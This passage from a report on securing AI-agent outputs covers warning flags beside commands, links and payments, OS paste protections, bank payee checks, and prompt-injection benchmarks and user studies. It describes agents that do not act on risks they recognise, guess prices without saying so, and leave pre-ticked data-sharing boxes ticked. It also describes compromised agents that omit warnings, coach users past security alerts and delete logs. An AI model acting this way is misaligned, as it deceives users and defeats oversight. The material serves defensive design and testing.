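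Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to share relevant information by default, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while leaving the decision to the person. It also calls for special caution with potentially destructive actions, because the moment before one is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. That reasoning applies equally to a destructive command that a person is about to copy.

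Both companies also want agents to get on with the work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The details the agent fills in are often what the user most needs to know about.

### Whether agents volunteer risks

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models identified risks far more often than they acted safely. The study used 328 simulated scenarios, such as one in which a user with a nearly full disk asks for help and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. When the researchers described such an action in general terms, models identified the risk more than 98 per cent of the time. When shown the full record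 of an agent's steps, they identified it 60 to 88 per cent of the time. When acting as the agent, they behaved safely only 5 to 26 per cent of the time.

Most of the models tested dated from 2024, so current ones may do better, but the gap between recognising a risk and acting safely was no smaller in the more capable models tested. The experiment measured actions, not warnings, but a model that can recognise a risk and still act unsafely could well fail to mention that risk when it gives a user a command to run.

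Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found cases in which agents noticed a problem and carried on while using websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they might not want. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, but left it ticked. On the same task, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped and asked the user. The researchers attribute this to safety policies that required both products to seek confirmation before sensitive actions. The test had only one task for each kind of dark pattern, but it suggests that an explicit rule about when to speak up is more dependable than the model's general awareness.

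Agents also make guesses without telling the user. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether separate monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent did not point out to the user.

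None of these experiments measured how often an agent warns users, without being asked, about risks in a link, command or form it gives them, so designers should not rely on the model to do this.

### What a useful flag looks like

A good warning is specific. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension they built that sends each chatbot exchange to a second model, by default from a different company. If the second model finds a problem, a small marker appears under the answer. Clicking it opens a short explanation that includes the type of problem and its severity, and the extension highlights the passage concerned. The team chose this design partly because people tend to stop noticing vague, generic warnings.

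In a two-week trial of the tool with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all reported being more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to any visible change in behaviour. Many of the problems the tool looked for, such as flattery and overconfidence, have no single moment at which the user should stop. A payment does, so a flag there may work better, but the trial result is still a good reason for the flag to tell the user what to do next as well as what the concern is.

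The extension also displayed a message when it found no problem. Flags for handoff artifacts should leave that message out. In the example of 200,000 outputs, the detector missed five harmful ones, and users would have seen a "no issues" message on all five.

A warning should also appear beside the part of the output it concerns. In the second part of the dark patterns research, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator. When supervising, they tended to look only where the agent went. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." People supervising an agent this way could easily miss a warning at the bottom of a long answer or in a separate panel.

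The supervisors avoided more of the dark patterns than people working alone, but the paper overstates the improvement. Its text reports improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, while its table shows improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone had already succeeded, and a decline in two. The supervisors often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, without recognising the dark pattern. They almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order.

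This supports showing the flag just before the person acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible. For a handoff artifact, the flag should appear above the copy button or next to the link, so the person sees it before the text leaves the agent's interface. It should also refer to the actual value, because someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in one of its details.

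Finally, a flag should offer a check that takes seconds. One participant in the aquarium task noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." A button to open the official price list might have changed that decision, but another general reminder to be careful probably would not have.

The check should point to evidence outside the agent's account. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished answers, using different summaries of how the agent had reached them. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The size of the difference is uncertain because each summary came with different questions, but participants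 praised the list of assumptions and some used it to find errors.

Their third study, also with 12 people, tested the display mentioned earlier that helped people find errors faster but increased false confidence. The display was built around requirements and assumptions, but it did not meaningfully improve accuracy. A quick check is therefore useful only if it gives a different result when something is wrong.

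### Poor and good flags

The flags below apply these principles to three invented cases. In each, software has found a particular reason for concern.

| Output | Poor flag | Good flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A command to free disk space | "Commands can be dangerous. Review carefully before running." | "This command permanently deletes 214 files, including 180 in your Photos folder. View the list, or move the files to the recycle bin instead." |
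| A link to a bank's login page | "Be careful when you click on links." | "This link goes to a different site from your bookmark for this bank. Open your bookmark instead." |
| A form for a payment of €8,400 | "AI can make mistakes. Check all details before you pay." | "This account number is from an email that arrived today. The signed contract has a different one. Compare them, then phone the supplier on the number in the contract." |

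The poor flag on the command would be equally true of a command that only lists files, so it doesn't help the person judge the risk of this command. The good flag describes what would happen to the person's photos, which someone who can't read commands can understand and make a decision about. It also offers the safer form, so the person doesn't have to choose between taking the risk and giving up. The numbers should come from a dry run on the person's own computer, not in a sandbox.

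The poor flag for the link leaves the person to judge an unfamiliar address, which is hard even for careful people. The good flag gives them a comparison to make instead, and a safe way to reach the bank. It doesn't call the link fraudulent, because banks sometimes use more than one domain and a false accusation would damage trust in later flags. If the person has no bookmark, the flag could suggest typing the address printed on their bank card.

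With the poor flag on the payment, the clerk has to check every field, though the agent has probably filled in most of them correctly. The good flag points to the one value in doubt and gives the reason. Opening the two documents takes seconds. The phone call takes longer, but the clerk needs to make it only because the numbers differ, and a few minutes matter little when €8,400 is at stake. The flag specifies the phone number in the contract because a fraudster could have put their own number in the email.

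### Flags that need to come from separate code

A compromised agent can leave out a warning or replace it with reassurance, as in the fraudulent supplier payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes more generally that the system that took an action may also write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify it.

An attacker can also make an agent write a false warning, as 0din's demonstration with Gemini showed, so people need a way to tell real warnings from text in the agent's answer. The interface should show warnings in an area that the model and web pages can't write to, as with approval displays built from the real action. Warnings should never include a phone number or link supplied by the model or by anything it has read.

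Separate code should produce every flag that depends on a checkable fact, such as where a link leads, which files a command would delete, whether an account number matches the company's records, whether an email has hidden recipients, or whether a package appears on a malware list. The code should read the artifact itself and compare it with records that the agent can't change.

Some risks are visible only to the agent. A link checker would not have caught that the aquarium price was a guess. The agent should therefore state its assumptions and report what it could not find, and the interface should attribute these remarks to the agent. The remarks can add a concern or make an existing flag more serious, but they should never remove or soften a flag from the code.

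A separate verifier can look for risks that fixed rules don't anticipate. In the experiment on risk knowledge, a verifier using the same underlying model as the agent examined each proposed action and criticised risky ones. The share of safe outcomes rose to between 45 and 80 per cent. Telling the agent to be careful raised it less, to between 17 and 69 per cent. A team would also need to know how often the verifier objects to harmless actions, which these percentages do not show.

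Using a separate model as the verifier helps less if it reads the same planted text as the agent, because an attacker can try to mislead both at once. The verifier should therefore receive facts that code has extracted, such as the payee and the source of the account number, and as little of the original text as possible. Like the agent, it should be able to add flags but not cancel the ones from code.

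Flags generated by code also miss some threats, such as malicious pages on genuine domains, and attackers can look for these gaps. For a new supplier, the software can only report that it has no earlier account number to compare. If the payment is large, that is reason enough to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

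## Adding a check at the place where the output is used

When a person copies an account number from an agent's interface into their bank's payment form, any flag the interface showed beside the number is not copied with it. The bank can still check the number, and in some ways it is better placed to do so. Its software checks the number that will be used for the payment, even if that differs from the one the person saw. The software also does not process an email that misled the agent, so text planted in that email cannot affect how it checks the number.

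But software at the point of use usually has no record of what the person meant to do. When a terminal receives a command to delete a folder, nothing in the command shows whether the person wanted to keep the contents. The more useful checks compare the agent's output with something the person supplied independently, such as a supplier's name or a saved login. A terminal has no such information, so it has to rely on cruder signs.

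### Apple's checks on pasted commands

Apple released macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026 with new protections against ClickFix, the trick of persuading people to paste a harmful command. One is an alert before the command runs. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, people see it only if they haven't opened Terminal, the Mac's built-in command-line program, for more than 30 days and have no common developer tools installed. The pasted text must also come from a program such as a popular browser, Mail or a messaging app. A new Mac shows no alert for the first 24 hours after setup.

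The macOS Terminal alert says "Possible malware, Paste blocked". Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* reports that the alert's text names "chat agents" among the usual sources of harmful instructions. Apple's support page *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, covered in mid-June by Christoffel (2026) in *Apple reveals why macOS might block your Terminal prompt*, also lists a "chat agent" as a source. People who are certain the command comes from a trusted source can click "Paste Anyway". Trust in the source is a poor test for a command from an agent, because a person may trust the agent without knowing where it found the command.

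The paste alert in macOS 26.4's Terminal doesn't depend on what the command does. Adam Codega, quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), found that Terminal checks the program the text came from against a list of 74 programs, and that even "hello world" can trigger the alert. Attackers therefore can't avoid the alert by rewording or encoding a command, but it also gives people no information about the command they are pasting.

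The Mac owner whose infection Huntress investigated copied the command from a browser, so an occasional Terminal user who did the same would now see the alert. They might still click through it, since they had read in the chat that the procedure was safe. The alert would have protected fewer of the people targeted in the later campaign that Trend Micro described, because they were looking for AI developer tools and many of them probably had developer tools already.

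The 30-day condition also means that someone who follows an agent's instructions in Terminal every week will not see the alert, even though they may understand the commands no better than a beginner.

#### Inspection after the paste

Apple's second check starts once the person has pasted the command, and it covers every terminal program. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, follows the programs that the command starts and any programs those start in turn. It checks any internet addresses involved against Apple's list of malicious sites and watches for behaviour typical of malware. If it detects either, it can block the activity. Encoding a command doesn't hide the address from this check, because the computer has to decode the address to use it.

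Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, reverse-engineered the software and found that macOS gives XProtect the pasted text and the names of the programs it was copied from and pasted into. Apple does not let other companies' security tools receive this information, so Wardle's free tool, BlockBlock, has to watch for the paste keyboard shortcut instead.

XProtect can miss a harmful command that doesn't resemble known malware. The blogger Dr. Drang, also quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection*, copied a command from Safari that ran a file from the internet and deleted a test folder, and no warning appeared. The file was presumably not on any list of malicious sites, and harmless programs often delete folders. XProtect would miss an agent's mistaken deletion command for the same reason.

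By 8 April, about two weeks after the release, attackers had found another route. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a fake Apple page, found by the Mac security company Jamf, that offered to free up disk space. A button on the page opened Script Editor, another built-in program that can run commands, with the attacker's script already filled in. The person only had to allow the program to open and then run the script, so there was no paste to block. macOS 26.4 showed a further warning that the script came from an unidentified developer. A third Apple protection scans such scripts, but it blocks only those that match known malware.

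Neither of Apple's pages gives figures for how many people see the paste alert, how many paste anyway or how many infections the inspection prevents. The public evidence is mainly individual cases. For example, *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) reports that Apple's protection blocked a malicious command promoted through a fake HBO Max advertisement.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) argues that such defences don't change people's habit of pasting text they can't read. People formed this habit because search engines and AI assistants often answer questions about Macs with commands. An agent could help by giving steps in the graphical interface instead, such as opening the storage settings to free disk space. However, *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* notes that menus move between versions of macOS, so a command may stay correct for longer.

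### The nearest equivalent on Windows

Windows Terminal warns people when they paste more than one line or more than 5 KiB of text. Microsoft's *Interaction settings in Windows Terminal* explains that each line is usually a separate command, so pasting several lines can run some before the person has read them. Both warnings are on by default, but users can turn them off, and neither appears when a harmful command fits on one short line.

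The multi-line warning may have had some effect. Early ClickFix pages sent people to Windows Terminal or a similar program, and later ones to the Run dialog, a small box for starting programs. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) suggests that attackers might have switched because the warnings deterred victims. The Run dialog also suited attackers because few ordinary users know what it can do. SecurityWeek describes a newer campaign that uses Windows Terminal again to evade detection.

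text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), a blog post by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, explains why Windows doesn't simply warn about every paste. He puts the share of harmless pastes at 99.99 per cent, as a rough figure. If a warning took ten seconds to deal with, people would spend about 28 hours on warnings for each harmful paste.

Lawrence describes a more selective check, in which a terminal could read the page address that major browsers attach to copied text and warn only about untrusted sites. But if someone copied a command from an agent's answer, that address would be the agent's own website. The check would be useful in this case only if the clipboard carried the agent's record of where it found the command.

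Companies can also restrict where people run commands. Microsoft recommends restricting the Run dialog and PowerShell, a command-line tool, where possible, but TechSpot's *Microsoft warns fake CAPTCHA pages tricking Windows users* notes that developers and administrators may need them. Detection software alone has not been enough. Each month in early 2025, Microsoft saw people run ClickFix commands on thousands of devices that had security monitoring switched on. In response, it collected the commands and blocked the new domains they contacted, but it does not report how far the number of devices fell.

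### Payee-name checks

Before a bank transfer goes out, a payee-name check compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. Britain's service is called Confirmation of Payee. Finextra's *Europe’s Instant Payments Regulation and the 9 October deadline, explained* reports that eurozone banks have had to provide the EU equivalent, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. The payer sees whether the names match before authorising the payment, and can still go ahead if they don't.

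In the earlier €8,400 payment example, the supplier's name came from a signed contract and the account number came from a fraudster's email. The fraudster's account is in someone else's name, so the bank would report a mismatch and the clerk would have a reason to phone the supplier. The check would probably also catch the false bank details in the Copilot demonstration if the user typed the name of the company they meant to pay.

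The bank's name check works because the name and the account number come from different sources. If the agent takes both from the fraudster's email, the fraudster can supply the account holder's real name and the bank will report a match. An agent can also defeat the check by trying to be helpful. If the bank reports a near match and shows the account holder's actual name, the agent might change the name on the form to match. The warning would then disappear, but the money would still go to the wrong account.

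Legitimate suppliers cause mismatches too, for instance when their trading name differs from the name on their account. In October 2025, Luxembourg's banking association (ABBL) advised people in *Payments* (2025) to update their saved lists of payees, which should remove some of these false alarms.

More than 320 British organisations now offer these checks, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The checks cover over 99 per cent of transfers on Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, and people make more than two million of them a day. The European scheme has over 2,700 participants, according to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026).

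#### The evidence on fraud

The British regulator calls Confirmation of Payee "a significant success story in preventing fraud", but gives no figure for how much it has prevented. The best recent evidence is Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which examines scams in which people authorise a payment themselves. The monthly value of these scams on Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, and the number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 to 35,000 a month.

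The evaluation attributes at least part of the fall to a rule, introduced that October, that requires payment firms to reimburse eligible victims. Its evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the highest rates. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists Confirmation of Payee, the name check, as outside the evaluation's scope. The regulator had also extended name checks to hundreds more firms in 2024, so comparing fraud before and after the rule can't separate its effect from that of the checks.

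A name check may reveal a scam in which the victim pays a different person from the one they intended, but not one in which the victim pays the intended person for goods or an investment that doesn't exist. Name checks also don't cover card payments, so one would not have helped Marcia Hannon, whose card company stopped the charge.

The reimbursement rule suggests that checks of all kinds might improve if the companies able to run them shared the losses. The bank that receives a stolen payment now pays half of any reimbursement, which gives it a new reason to look for criminals among its own customers. A terminal maker or package registry generally doesn't pay when its users suffer a loss. The British rule covers individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities, but not a large company whose clerk pays a false invoice. A bank may also refuse reimbursement if the customer did not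 take enough care, and it can consider, among other things, whether they heeded its warnings.

### Browser blocklists and password managers

Browsers check web addresses against lists of known phishing and malware sites and show a warning if they find a match. In the 2013 study of browser warnings mentioned earlier, most people turned back at such warnings. Most warnings about agents have been much less effective, but the browser result covers only sites already on the lists.

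Once someone had reported the imitation Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended, a blocklist could have stopped other people from opening it. A blocklist would be much less useful against the malicious chats on claude.ai and chatgpt.com, because blocking the whole site would also block everyone else's chats. Browsers also don't check addresses that a program contacts by itself, so the malicious addresses that models put into code need a filter on the network or in the development tools.

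A password manager is better suited to false login links. It stores each login with the site's domain and offers to fill in the password only on that domain. It offers nothing on an imitation of the bank's page, however convincing the page looks and however recently the criminal registered the domain. This would help with the wrong login addresses that Netcraft found and with the fake login link in the HashJack tests.

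A password manager protects the person only if they have saved the login and treat the missing offer to fill it in as a warning. They can also bypass this protection by copying the password from the manager and pasting it into the page. TechRadar's *Windows 11 will now warn you when you copy and paste* describes a test version of Windows that warned people who did this, but only with their Windows password. Passkeys replace the password with a cryptographic key tied to the genuine site, so the person has no password to paste. A criminal's page can still ask for other information, such as a card number.

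### Package delays and allowlists

Package managers, the programs that install packages, can refuse any package published too recently, such as in the past week. If an attacker has just registered a package under a name that a model invented, the install command fails, and the registry has time to find and remove the malware. An attacker can get around the rule by waiting. Teams also need a way to make exceptions, because the rule delays urgent security fixes.

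An allowlist permits only packages that the organisation has approved. A command to install a package with an invented name therefore fails, even if somebody has registered that name. The allowlist also blocks lookalike packages that have existed for years, which a delay would let through. However, somebody has to review every new package a developer wants. If the reviewer is in a hurry, a name that looks plausible to the developer may look plausible to them too.

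There is little direct evidence on how much harm password managers, package delays or allowlists prevent when an agent supplies the link or package name. Few developers have probably come across a malicious package under a name that an AI invented, since Churilov found that hardly anyone had registered such names. A small team might therefore start with a delay, which takes little effort, and use an allowlist only on computers that hold customers' data or publish software.

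### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it inspects | What it misses | How easily a person gets past it | Earlier case it could stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's paste alert | The program the text came from, and how recently the person used Terminal | Regular Terminal users, developers, and routes other than pasting | One click | Command in a shared chat, for an occasional Terminal user |
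| Apple's inspection after pasting | Addresses and behaviour of the programs a command starts | New malware, and mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder | Apple describes no button to continue | Command in a shared chat, if XProtect recognises the malware |
| Windows Terminal's paste warnings | Number of lines and amount of text | Short one-line commands | One click, or by turning the warnings off | Multi-line commands only |
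| Payee-name check | Whether the name fits the account | Scams in which the name is the fraudster's own, and card payments | By confirming the payment | False bank details from Copilot |
| Browser blocklist | The web address | New sites, and harmful pages on genuine sites | Usually a few clicks | Imitation bank page, once reported |
| Password manager | Whether the domain fits the saved login | Sites with no saved login | By copying the password | Wrong or fake login link |
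| Package delay | Publication date | Malicious packages older than the delay | By changing a setting, unless the company locks it | Newly registered invented package |
| Package allowlist | Whether the organisation approved the package | Approved packages that later turn malicious | Hard, if the computer can't reach the public registry | Any invented package |

The table omits false support numbers because none of these checks examines a number before someone dials it. The first chance to intervene may come when the caller makes a payment, and by then the scammer has had time to explain away any warning.

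An agent can also persuade a person to ignore a warning, because the person often reads its instructions just before seeing the warning. A compromised agent could tell them to expect Apple's alert and click "Paste Anyway". Designers should therefore forbid the agent from giving instructions for bypassing security warnings, and have separate code check its answers for such instructions. If a check blocks a command, the agent should not offer another way to get the same result, such as Script Editor. For payments, the person should enter the payee's name on the form, or the form should take it from the company's own supplier records.

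Designers also need to test these checks with their own product. Apple's guide lists browsers and messaging apps as sources that trigger the paste alert, but does not mention desktop apps for AI agents. A command copied from one of these apps might therefore reach Terminal without an alert, even though the same command copied from the agent's website would trigger one.

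## Testing the chain with people in it, and recording who did what

A designer can quickly check whether Apple's paste alert appears for a particular app, but needs an experiment to find out how many people run the command anyway. The usual security benchmarks for agents don't measure this, because they stop when the agent has finished, and several do little to assess what it told the user.

### What benchmarks count as a successful attack

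*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, with attackers' goals to make 629 tests. An attack counts as successful if the agent "executes the malicious actions". One goal is to send a phishing link to a colleague called Alice. If the agent instead puts the link in its answer to the user, the attack counts as a failure because Alice receives nothing, even though the user may well click the link.

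AgentDojo's code for grading ordinary tasks reads both the agent's answer and the state of the simulated programs, so a team could grade attacks the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that isolating an agent's tools would not stop planted text that only changes a result, such as which hotel the agent recommends. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes success in AgentDojo only in terms of the programs' state, such as whether an email was sent or money moved.

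Some successors kept this focus. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has longer and less predictable tasks but still measures whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their scores, so the researchers told them to finish without asking. That makes defences easier to compare, but it removes a safeguard that real users might have. *AutoDojo* (2026) reuses AgentDyn's 560 pairs of tasks and attacks. In *LivePI* (2026), a language model judges the whole record, including the final answer, but the only examples of a successful attack in its instructions are actions, such as running untrusted code or starting a transfer.

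A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) came closer to testing deception. The judge read the agent's last reply as well as its tool calls. One criterion for the attack, concealment, required that the reply give no hint that the agent had noticed the malicious instruction.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks, revising the planted text after each failure for up to 64 attempts. The attacks on GPT-5.5 achieved 81.4 per cent of the goals that required only changing the agent's answer and 28.5 per cent of those that required changing state, such as altering a file. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 40.6 and 7.9 per cent. A benchmark limited to state changes would therefore make both models look much safer than they are for someone who acts on their answers. However, not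 every changed answer is dangerous, and the researchers did not test what a reader would do with it.

Before revision, the attacks, mostly collected from real websites, succeeded in only 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. Testing with fixed attack text can therefore greatly understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Benchmarks can overstate how often attacks succeed, too. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that Agent Security Bench counted any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool did something harmless. An agent with a low attack success rate can also be useless. In AgentDyn, a GPT-4o agent protected by one filter carried out under 1 per cent of the attacks but completed none of its ordinary tasks, even without an attack.

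### A procedure for testing the whole chain

A team should first choose which artifacts to test, based on records of what its agent hands over most often and what could cause the largest losses. It then needs a marker for each, so that acting on the artifact leaves a trace without hurting anyone.

| Artifact | Harmless marker | Effect to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link | A page that the team owns | A visit to the page |
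| Command | A command that only creates an empty file in a test environment | The file appears |
| Payment form | A wrong account in a simulated bank | A simulated transfer to that account |
| Support number | A number that the team owns | A call, which a recorded explanation answers |
| Draft | A reference to a document that doesn't exist | The participant submits the draft with the reference still in it |

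The team first tests the agent alone to measure how often attacks alter its output. They plant the marker in material the agent reads, count how often the marker reaches the artifact, and revise the planted text when the marker doesn't.

The second stage measures people, and every participant should receive an altered artifact. If the attack worked only 10 per cent of the time, the team would need 2,900 participants to get 290 who received one. *Are You Sure?* reports that its attacks succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time with GPT-4o in tests run before recruitment. Replaying a recorded answer would give every participant the same material.

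Participants should have an ordinary task to finish and no hint that the test is about security. Software records whether they act. The team asks only afterwards what, if anything, seemed unusual, because asking earlier would put people on guard. The team should report the rates of noticing and acting separately. People who notice a problem and still act may need an easier way to stop, while people who notice nothing need a better display or flag.

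The test also needs sound artifacts for comparison. If 30 per cent of participants make the altered payment and 90 per cent make a sound one, they can evidently tell the two apart to some extent. If the figure is 30 per cent for both payments, most participants probably didn't finish the task. Sound artifacts also show how often a new warning stops people from doing legitimate work.

The score should be based on what actually happened. In the tests of *The Verifiable Action Card*, the server recorded which forms it received, so an agent that falsely claimed to have submitted a form got no credit, and an action that went through before the block still counted.

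### How many participants a test needs

Suppose 30 per cent of people act on a harmful artifact with the current design, and the team hopes a new one will reduce this to 20 per cent. A common standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

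n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of unsafe action, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people per group.

| Unsafe action with the current design | With the new design | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
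| 30% | 15% | 118 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,248 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 10 takes more than four times as many people. A pilot with 20 people per group can reveal a confusing button, but it can't show that one warning works better than another unless the difference is very large.

Participants in *Are You Sure?* earned €9 an hour for sessions of about 40 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 291 people would cost about €3,500 before recruitment fees, which a company that sells an agent can afford.

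Giving each person several altered artifacts saves money, but the same person's decisions are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. If each participant sees three artifacts and the correlation between their decisions is 0.2, the team needs about 40 per cent more decisions than if they were independent, or roughly 136 people per group. The test also becomes less realistic, since someone who catches the first problem will look for the next.

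Even if none of 100 participants acts on the altered artifact, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

### Simulated approvers and real participants

Tests with simulated approvers cost much less, but their results can be too optimistic. When the screen showed the exact action, the language models in *Approve What, Exactly?* refused nearly every attack, while the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved many unsafe requests. The two studies used different requests, so the gap doesn't measure how far models differ from people. But people in a hurry may skip lines that a model would process.

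A model simulating the approver reads everything on the screen, so it can expose a display that leaves out a crucial fact. If the model can't find the problem, a person probably can't either. A team can run this test before every release, but running one model 1,000 times does not replace 1,000 participants, because the runs tend to miss the same problems.

It makes sense to use models to discard bad designs and people to choose among the rest. The team should also give the models and the people the same artifacts at least once. If the two rank the designs differently, the models' results are a poor guide to which design to choose.

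### The ethics of deceiving participants

If participants know the purpose of a test, it measures how they behave when they expect a trick, so some deception is hard to avoid. *Are You Sure?* obtained informed consent under a protocol approved by an ethics board, but its tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks. Paid volunteers can also leave without risking their jobs.

Employees have less choice about taking part. At UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, staff knew that simulated phishing emails would come but not when. The employer promised that the results would not affect their employment. Afterwards, it gave training to some of those who clicked but did not otherwise debrief staff. The university's review board decided that the later analysis was not human-subjects research, because the data already existed and was anonymous. Employees therefore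 had no separate chance to refuse the use of their clicks as data.

Tests of agents should include a debriefing. Many people who missed the attacks in *Are You Sure?* trusted AI more afterwards, so a test without an explanation could leave participants more vulnerable to attacks than before. The team should also let participants withdraw their data, keep individual results from managers, and avoid involving anyone who hasn't agreed to take part, such as a real supplier who receives a false invoice.

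### Whether training helps

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health that covered 19,789 employees and ten simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. Those in the control group who clicked a link saw an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about that email.

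Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Across the ten emails, an average of about 13.8 per cent of untrained employees and 12.0 per cent of trained ones clicked, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. The choice of email mattered far more, with fewer than 2 per cent clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 31 per cent on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

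The effect was small partly because employees barely looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the training. Those who completed interactive training were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

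*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, a 52 per cent fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of simulated emails with immediate feedback. The paper acknowledges that its design reduced other influences but did not fully remove them. For example, clicks fell during the summer holidays partly because people ignored their email. Given the large differences between emails in San Diego, attributing a fall over time to training also requires an untrained comparison group, since the later emails may simply be easier to spot.

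*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another field study, found that phishing training works mainly as a periodic reminder, because employees rarely read the content. It concludes that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge. If that also holds for agents, a rare, specific flag beside the artifact should help more than a course taken months earlier, because the reminder comes when the person needs it.

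*Are You Sure?* makes a stronger claim for learning from experience, and proposes using its simulated attacks as a "security flight simulator". It reports that over 90 per cent of participants who perceived the risks said they would be more cautious, but elsewhere it attributes the figure to participants whom the agent had deceived. If the first description is right, the figure leaves out most of the people who missed the attacks and need the lesson most. Either way, the figure records what people said immediately afterwards, and participants' accounts of their checking had been a poor guide to what they noticed.

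Simulated attacks still deserve a proper trial, since explaining automation bias helped somewhat in Skitka's experiment. A company could randomly give half its staff the simulated attacks, then put a harmless altered artifact into everyone's work a month later. The trial would need nearly 6,000 people in each group to detect an effect as small as San Diego's with one test per person.

### Records that connect an action to an output

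A test is designed to record who did what, but after a real loss an investigator has to reconstruct it. The platform for *Are You Sure?* logged the conversation, the user's timed actions on the screen, the model's internal trace and the events in the underlying software. A working agent needs similar records, as well as evidence from the point of use. For a false supplier payment, the records and evidence would include the following.

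| Stage | What to record | What the investigator can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | The email the agent read, when it read it, and a stored copy or fingerprint | Whether the false account number was already there |
| Artifact | The exact draft, an identifier, and the versions of the model and its instructions | Whether the agent changed the number |
| Display | What the screen showed, including flags and hidden or collapsed parts | Whether the clerk could have seen the problem |
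| Person's action | Edits, copying, approval and times, under the clerk's own account | Whether the clerk changed the draft or dismissed a flag |
| Effect | The bank's record of the payee, account, amount and time | Whether the bank paid the account in the draft |

The display is the easiest of these to overlook. A log showing that the software generated a warning doesn't prove that the warning appeared on screen, or that it was above the copy button rather than three screens below it.

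Connecting the last two stages is harder, because a bank doesn't receive the draft's identifier when a clerk types in the number. The investigator can match the account, amount and time instead. For a command, the agent's interface can store a fingerprint of the copied text, and a company-managed terminal can store a fingerprint of the text it runs. If the fingerprints match, the person very likely ran what they copied from the agent. A record of copying alone doesn't show that the person ran anything.

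The agent must not be able to change these records, because a compromised agent may delete the evidence, as one did in *Are You Sure?*. The logs also contain private emails and account numbers, so few people should have access to them, and they should be deleted on fixed dates. Those dates should be late enough to investigate attacks that plant text in an agent's memory and take effect weeks later.

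### Who answers for the harm

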